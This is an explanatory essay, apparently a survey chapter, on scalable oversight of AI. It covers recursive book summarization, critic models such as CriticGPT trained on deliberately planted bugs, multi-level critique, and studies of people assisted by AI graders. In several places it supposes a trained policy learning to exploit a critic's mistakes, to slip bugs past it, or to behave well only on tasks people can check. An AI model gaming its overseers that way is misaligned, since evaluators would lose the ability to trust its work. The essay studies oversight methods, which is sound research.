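This is striking because a comparison indicates only which of two summaries is better, while a written summary contains about a hundred well-chosen words. A likely explanation is that once the model can write a decent summary, it learns little from another example, whereas a comparison concerns mistakes it still makes.

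The result supports the claim by Leike and colleagues that judging is often easier than demonstrating. But the labelers in this comparison had read the whole passage and needed no assistance, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning keeps its advantage when labelers have to rely on a model's account of the text.

### Mistakes that move up the tree

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

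This mistake is difficult to correct at the next level. The researchers told labelers to judge each summary only against its direct input, which at this level is the model's own earlier summaries. By this standard, a summary that repeats the marriage proposal is accurate, and one that omits it might lose points for missing an important event.

One of the model's summaries of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* shows how bad the result can be. The novel's narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the summary, the crash kills her best friend Mo, who survives in the novel, and the boyfriend of Finn's sister becomes the brother of Finn's brother. Readers of the book gave the summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy.

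Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than summaries at any single level, as we would expect if mistakes accumulate. In a typical book, a detail passes through four summaries on its way to the top. If each one had a 95% chance of reporting it correctly, about 81% of the details that reached the top would be correct. (The 95% is made up.)

The final summary can omit something important even when there is no mistake at any level. Two characters may fall in love through dozens of small gestures, each too minor to include in the summary of its passage, so the final summary leaves out the love story. A clue in a mystery can be lost in the same way. Labelers complained that many summaries read like lists of events and missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he was president.

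Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers use the lower-level summaries as an aid and consult the book when something looked wrong. They decided against this mainly because their models couldn't take in enough text. Consulting the book would also have made the labelers' work harder and the software more complicated.

Training on the upper levels didn't help either. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary combining them did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The last large model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers never found out why and couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

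One of their possible explanations matters for recursive reward modeling. Labelers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which means that poor work at one level made human judgment less reliable at the next. In the earlier formula for errors passing between agents, *a* represents this effect. The experiment suggests that *a* is greater than zero, but it doesn't show whether *a* is small enough for the errors to level off.

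### Which of the two proposals this was

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific version of iterated amplification that splits the task in a fixed way and trains on the smallest pieces first. They say it is also a form of recursive reward modeling if we think of the lower-level summaries as help for the person judging the higher-level ones.

The first description fits better because the method splits up the task as well as its evaluation. The method also uses a learned reward, as DeepMind proposed, but iterated amplification allows for that too.

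The book experiment is a better test of amplification than the five puzzles of 2018 because people rather than a script wrote and judged the answers. But a program still did all the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or models can divide a less orderly task. The researchers also never trained a model to summarize a whole book directly. That last distillation step would have needed a model that could read a whole book, and it would have saved little computation because most of it went into summarizing the passages. The finished system therefore had to work through the entire tree for every new book.

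The book project is a much weaker test of recursive reward modeling. None of its models learned to find flaws in a finished piece of work, which is what the assistants do in DeepMind's fantasy novel example. The labelers also had no way to check the summaries they were given as help, so a perfectly trained policy would have received the highest reward for faithfully summarizing false summaries.

The project shows that people can supervise a 12-hour task in pieces that take a few minutes each. Judging or writing one piece was more than 50 times faster than reading a book and summarizing it. In the time that the labelers spent on about 100,000 pieces, they could have written at most 2,000 whole-book summaries. OpenAI called the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. However, the books were hard to judge only because they were long. Any labeler could understand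 every passage, which isn't true of a new proof or a chip design.

### Models that can read the whole novel

Newer models can process a whole book without the tree. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 the full text of 25 classics, each in a single prompt. These models can take in about a million tokens, roughly 500 times as many as GPT-3. They usually wrote more complete summaries with the full text than from memory. For a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were sometimes better, so a model doesn't necessarily make good use of a book that fits in its prompt.

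*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with summaries from Wikipedia. The best models covered the books well. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters on average, compared with 22% for the Wikipedia summaries. But most of the models gave too much weight to endings, and more so when they had the full text. The 2021 model instead concentrated on the early parts of a book.

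Splitting can help even when the text fits in the model's context window. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, found that a weaker model working on separate chunks can beat GPT-4o reading a long input at once. They attribute errors to connections between chunks, confusion that grows with input length, and poor merging of the partial results. Splitting reduces the confusion but introduces the other two problems, which spoiled many of the 2021 summaries.

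Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a remedy much like the one the OpenAI team had to give up. They used the same kind of tree, but gave the model relevant passages from the original text whenever it merged summaries. This made the final summaries of novels and court documents better and more accurate. Labelers would probably benefit from the original text too, though the study didn't test this.

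*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a more flexible successor to the program that cut up the books. The model itself determines how to examine and divide a long prompt, and calls itself on the pieces. This worked on inputs more than ten times longer than the model could otherwise take in, and it beat ordinary prompting on shorter ones. The method is closer to what Christiano had in mind than cutting a book every 450 words, but it doesn't address how a person can judge the result.

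A person still needs about 12 hours to read a novel. The tree of summaries gave labelers short texts to check and let anyone trace a suspicious sentence in the final summary back to the passage it came from. A model that reads the whole book and writes one summary provides neither, so its trainers need another way to check claims such as Mo's death in the crash.

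## Training critics to help human evaluators

A *critic* is a model trained to read another model's work and describe what is wrong with it. A person then decides whether the criticism is correct. For example, a labeler who hasn't read *In an Instant* can't know that Mo survives the crash, but could confirm it in a minute if a critic pointed to the right page. In DeepMind's proposal, one use of A1 would be as a critic.

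### Hidden flaws in short summaries

OpenAI tried this soon after the book project. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarize one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the story is about a king in the video game Minecraft. The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the game.

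The critic learned by imitating labelers' critiques, without a reward model. The same network also wrote summaries, so it could use what it had learned about a text for both tasks, as in Christiano's design with a planner and a supervisor.

In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model and could accept, edit or ignore each one. With this help, labelers found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

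Labelers might have listed more flaws because they accepted critiques that were wrong. To test this, the researchers asked some labelers to write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic's help. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid, and 71% of the assisted ones. The critic therefore helped people find more real flaws without making them noticeably more likely to accept wrong critiques. But even with help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws on a task that took about ten minutes at most.

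Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this result made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard. He also offered another explanation, that the labelers may not have been very careful. If so, the critic mostly made up for lapses in attention, whereas recursive reward modeling needs critics that can help with flaws that careful people can't find.

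### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A model may be able to tell that a summary is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing three abilities of the same model:

- *Generating*: the model writes one summary.
- *Detecting*: the model writes two summaries and picks the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- *Critiquing*: the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. People judge the critiques, and the summary with the less serious flaw wins.

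People then rate the resulting summaries. Suppose that summaries chosen by detecting beat a single summary 62% of the time, and those chosen by critiquing do so 56% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) The six-point difference would suggest that the model detects some flaws it doesn't put into words.

The models were better at detecting flaws in summaries than at critiquing the summaries, and the gap stayed about the same as the models became more capable. The same was true on a logic puzzle. On addition and reading comprehension questions, the models were better at critiquing than at detecting flaws. This is possible because critiquing gets some help from whoever checks the critiques.

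An assistant that detects a flaw but can't explain it gives the user nothing to check. Suppose A1 detects that A2's payment program will fail, but can only report that something looks wrong. If the user accepts the report, A1's verdict replaces the user's judgment. If the user ignores it, A2 gets a high score for a faulty program, and reinforcement learning would then favor flaws that A1 can't explain.

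The gap doesn't necessarily mean the model has found a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this person makes more mistakes. Leike called the gap surprisingly small and said his team had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem in toy tasks or in code. However, he was worried that the gap didn't shrink in larger models.

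### A critic trained on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, came closer to DeepMind's proposal by using reward modeling to train the critic itself. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
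2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the code, along with their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict such rankings, and the critic trains to get high scores from it.

Evaluators can't tell whether a critique has missed a bug they don't know about, a problem that could affect the training of any assistant. The planted bugs solve it because the person who inserted a bug can check whether the critique mentions it. Contractors agreed less often about critiques of unedited code, and critics trained only on such code were much worse. Planting flaws is therefore a practical way for people to train an assistant on work they would struggle to review. But the planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the bugs ChatGPT usually made,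 so a critic might learn to look for the wrong things.

OpenAI also asked contractors to review code without a critic. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took around 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues plot the detection rates without listing them. They think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

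Other contractors compared the reviews without knowing who had written them. They preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time when the code had planted bugs, and 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the bugs itself.

### Missed bugs and invented bugs

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial matters, much more often than people did. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include a real bug, and the more likely it is to include a false one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

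reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the system chooses the short critique. With λ = 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, so it chooses the long one.

The best λ depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A cautious critic finds 12 of the bugs and raises false alarms about 8 sound programs, while a thorough critic finds 16 and raises false alarms about 24. Suppose the user also recognizes every real bug the critic reports, but believes one false alarm in four.

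| Critic | Faulty programs approved | Sound programs rejected | Wrong judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Thorough | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The two critics lead to the same number of wrong judgments, but those judgments could affect a policy differently. A policy trained with the cautious critic can leave in more bugs without being penalized, while one trained with the thorough critic may learn to avoid a safe function because the critic keeps flagging it. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training. Finding out would have required collecting separate feedback and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

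They also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. The contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. The teams' reviews were much more complete than those by contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by contractors working alone. CriticGPT alone did not match the teams' combination of completeness and accuracy at any setting of λ.

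This is roughly the division of labor DeepMind had in mind. The user adds value mostly by removing false claims, and will probably miss any bug that the critic misses.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless" in ChatGPT's training data. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much a critique improves a person's judgment, because CriticGPT also selected the answers that were reviewed with critiques. But it shows that a critic can help developers find bad training data.

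McAleese and colleagues didn't run the most important test, which is to train the code-writing model on the assisted judgments. We therefore don't know whether the model would have written better code or learned to write bugs that CriticGPT misses. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into people's judgments.

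### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Leike's case for the approach is that evaluating work is easier than producing it. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) sorts tasks into levels to explain how far the approach could go. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone, but at each higher level they need help from an assistant trained on tasks from the level below. Writing a large program might be a level-two task, because an assistant can point out bugs and a person can confirm them. If confirming a bug takes a complicated test, the person may need another assistant to check the test.

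The CriticGPT results support part of this argument. Experienced contractors who had most of an hour still missed many bugs, so evaluating code from scratch was not easy. Checking a bug that the critic had pointed out seems to have been easier, since contractors working with the critic removed many of its false claims. Recursive reward modeling relies on people checking problems that a critic points out, but it also needs a critic that can find those problems from scratch.

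Leike gave exceptions to the rule that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Most buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label claims, because taking it reveals very little and they would need a laboratory to find out. Code may be just as hard to judge if it isn't safe to run. The contractors could run the programs they reviewed, but if a program might attack the computer, a reviewer has to find the flaw by reading. Leike thought it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch. Evaluation may therefore stop being the easier task when people have the most reason to distrust the system.

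Saunders and colleagues point out that some questions don't lead to simpler ones. To judge a plan for dealing with climate change, a person might need answers to difficult economic questions, and those answers might depend on predictions about the climate. An assistant for either subject would first require an assistant for the other.

Even when a task breaks down into levels, people have to know which level they are on. Otherwise they may rely on an assistant for something nobody has trained it to do. Leike worried that a model could become better than people at recognizing the level, and learn to behave well only on tasks that people could check. He called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem, but agreed with an audience member that level two alone would get us very far.

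### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested whether adding more levels of critique helps. Its participants were 32 college graduates, who were given multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a participant read two other people's answers with their reasoning, then wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the second level, a participant also read two such critiques before choosing. At the third, a participant also read two critiques of those critiques.

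In a second experiment, AI models wrote everything except the final judgment. The models were two versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. These tests were harder, and both models did better on them than the participants did alone. The table shows how often the participants chose the correct answer.

| Test | Written by | Alone | First level | Second level | Third level |
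|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | People | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| English | People | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Harder mathematics | Smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Harder mathematics | Larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English | Smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Harder English | Larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

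The first level made the biggest difference in almost every case. This is good evidence that judging answers can be easier than producing them, because the same group of people did both.

The evidence for deeper levels is much weaker. A third-level judgment takes about as much work as seven separate answers. On the first mathematics test, taking a majority vote among seven independent human answers raised accuracy from 66.3% to 85.9%. A vote among second-level judgments, with the same total effort as the third level, reached 91.2%. The third level reached 93.8%, a difference of less than two questions out of 64.

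With AI critiques, the third level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. If these tests also had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, participants got one, two and three fewer questions right in those cases and five more right in the fourth. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a third level helps or hurts.

In ten of twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output from the level below. This is encouraging, because the models were better than the people at answering the questions. But the researchers left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, two answers from the same model would often differ, which would alert a person to a possible mistake. Without those differences, people might have done much worse.

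Experiments with AI models alone suggest how serious this could be. Each level of critique mostly repeated the mistakes of the level below. When a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 judged two wrong answers to a difficult question, it gave the correct answer only 1.1% of the time, and two more levels of critique raised this only to 1.3%. When only one answer was wrong, it was correct slightly more than half the time at every level.

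These models were only instructed to criticize critiques, not trained to do it, whereas DeepMind proposes training each assistant for its own task. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest training models to identify critical errors, which might give better results.

### People follow an assistant that is wrong

A good assistant has to help people when it is right without misleading them when it is wrong. Three studies measured both effects, but they aren't fully independent, because Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them.

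In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI fact-checker whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, was accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rated its own confidence lowest, a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

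The researchers then tested nine ways to help people judge the difficult sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. With this help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. This is promising for recursive reward modeling because people benefited from an assistant that was worse than they were at judging these sentences.

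When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on the others, despite several warnings that the AI could be wrong. Showing them two opposing arguments avoided this problem but didn't improve accuracy either.

In a later round, when people had more experience, they were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without assistance. The quotations, which had been the most effective help, no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, made people less accurate. Assistance that helps new evaluators may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

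Two studies from 2026 tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) used 1,886 questions on subjects such as science, long stories and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues) used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

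| Study | Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | The AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues | The AI's three likeliest answers, with explanations | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Smaller questions, many already answered by the AI | +11.5 | −14.4 |

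In Shi and colleagues' study, every kind of help worked when the AI was right, but none clearly helped people correct it when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong and people saw its three most likely answers, they judged only 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.7% without help. Their accuracy in recognizing detailed plans as unsafe also fell from 89.7% without help to between 81% and 85% with it, depending on the kind of help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove the help caused these changes.

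Average accuracy can hide the harm that help does when the AI is wrong. With smaller questions as help, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, because the gains on the roughly 63% of questions the AI got right slightly outweighed the losses on the rest. If the two effects had stayed the same size, help would have made no net difference at an AI error rate of about 44%, and would have lowered accuracy by about four points at 60%.

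During reinforcement learning, A2 could learn to exploit A1's mistakes. This could push A1 past the break-even point, so that help that was useful at the start of training becomes harmful. None of the three studies could observe this because they didn't train a policy against the assisted judgments.

Splitting up the evaluation also gave mixed results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divide questions into parts and leave the uncertain parts to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long stories, 18 for expert-level questions and 10 for factual ones, though each figure comes from at most 30 questions. It didn't help people detect deception. The researchers think the model divided up the topic of a conversation and left out whether the AI in it was being deceptive. This is a real example of the danger Leike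 and colleagues described in 2018, where the evaluation leaves out something important.

### AI graders that replace the user

In DeepMind's proposal, the assistant only informs the user, who judges the work. An AI grader instead judges the work directly, and the policy trains on its verdict. Jain and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI raters, and cite Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and its choices train a reward model for harmlessness. People write the principles but don't compare those answers. In the MONA programming experiment, a copy of Gemini also acted as a grader, evaluating the agent's tests.

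Replacing people can make the training signal more accurate. The AI fact-checker made about half as many mistakes as individual people did in the first round. An AI grader is also faster and cheaper, and doesn't get tired. But no user is there to notice when it makes a mistake.

The combined system in the fact-checking study falls between the two approaches. People judged 280 sentences, and the AI decided the other 1,638 alone. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 mistakes across all the sentences, including about 125 in those that no person would check. The combined system's overall accuracy of 91.3% is still very good for measuring how often a chatbot is wrong, but those 125 mistakes are more worrying when training a chatbot, because it could learn to exploit them.

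A second AI grader would catch some of these mistakes, but probably fewer than a person would. Shi and colleagues compared Gemini with Anthropic's Sonnet and found that the two tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an AI is assisting a human evaluator or doing the grading itself. When Shi and colleagues divided questions about different cultures into smaller ones, the AI had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. A user who accepts nearly everything the assistant suggests adds very little to its judgment.

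An AI grader can also be part of a recursive scheme. Jain and colleagues point out that even if AI graders do all the rating, people may still train them. If an earlier grader helped those people, this would be much like DeepMind's proposal, in which a reward model also stands in for an assisted user. It matters whether people can still correct the grader and are good enough at it.

### Whether anyone has trained several rounds

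None of these critique and assistance experiments included the successive rounds of training that DeepMind proposed in 2018. Saunders and colleagues suggested training a model on assisted judgments as a next step. McAleese and colleagues described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and didn't know whether they would work for later steps.

CriticGPT's training included a small element of recursion. The researchers twice updated the critic that contractors used while planting bugs, so earlier critics influenced what later ones learned. But the contractors used these critics only to check that a bug was hard to find. They judged the new critiques by comparing them with a bug they had planted themselves, so they didn't have to rely on an earlier critic.

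The book project came closer in one respect, because labelers judged summaries that relied on the model's earlier work, but it didn't train critics. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that empirical tests of recursive reward modeling and debate were still limited. AI companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so one may have gone further in private.
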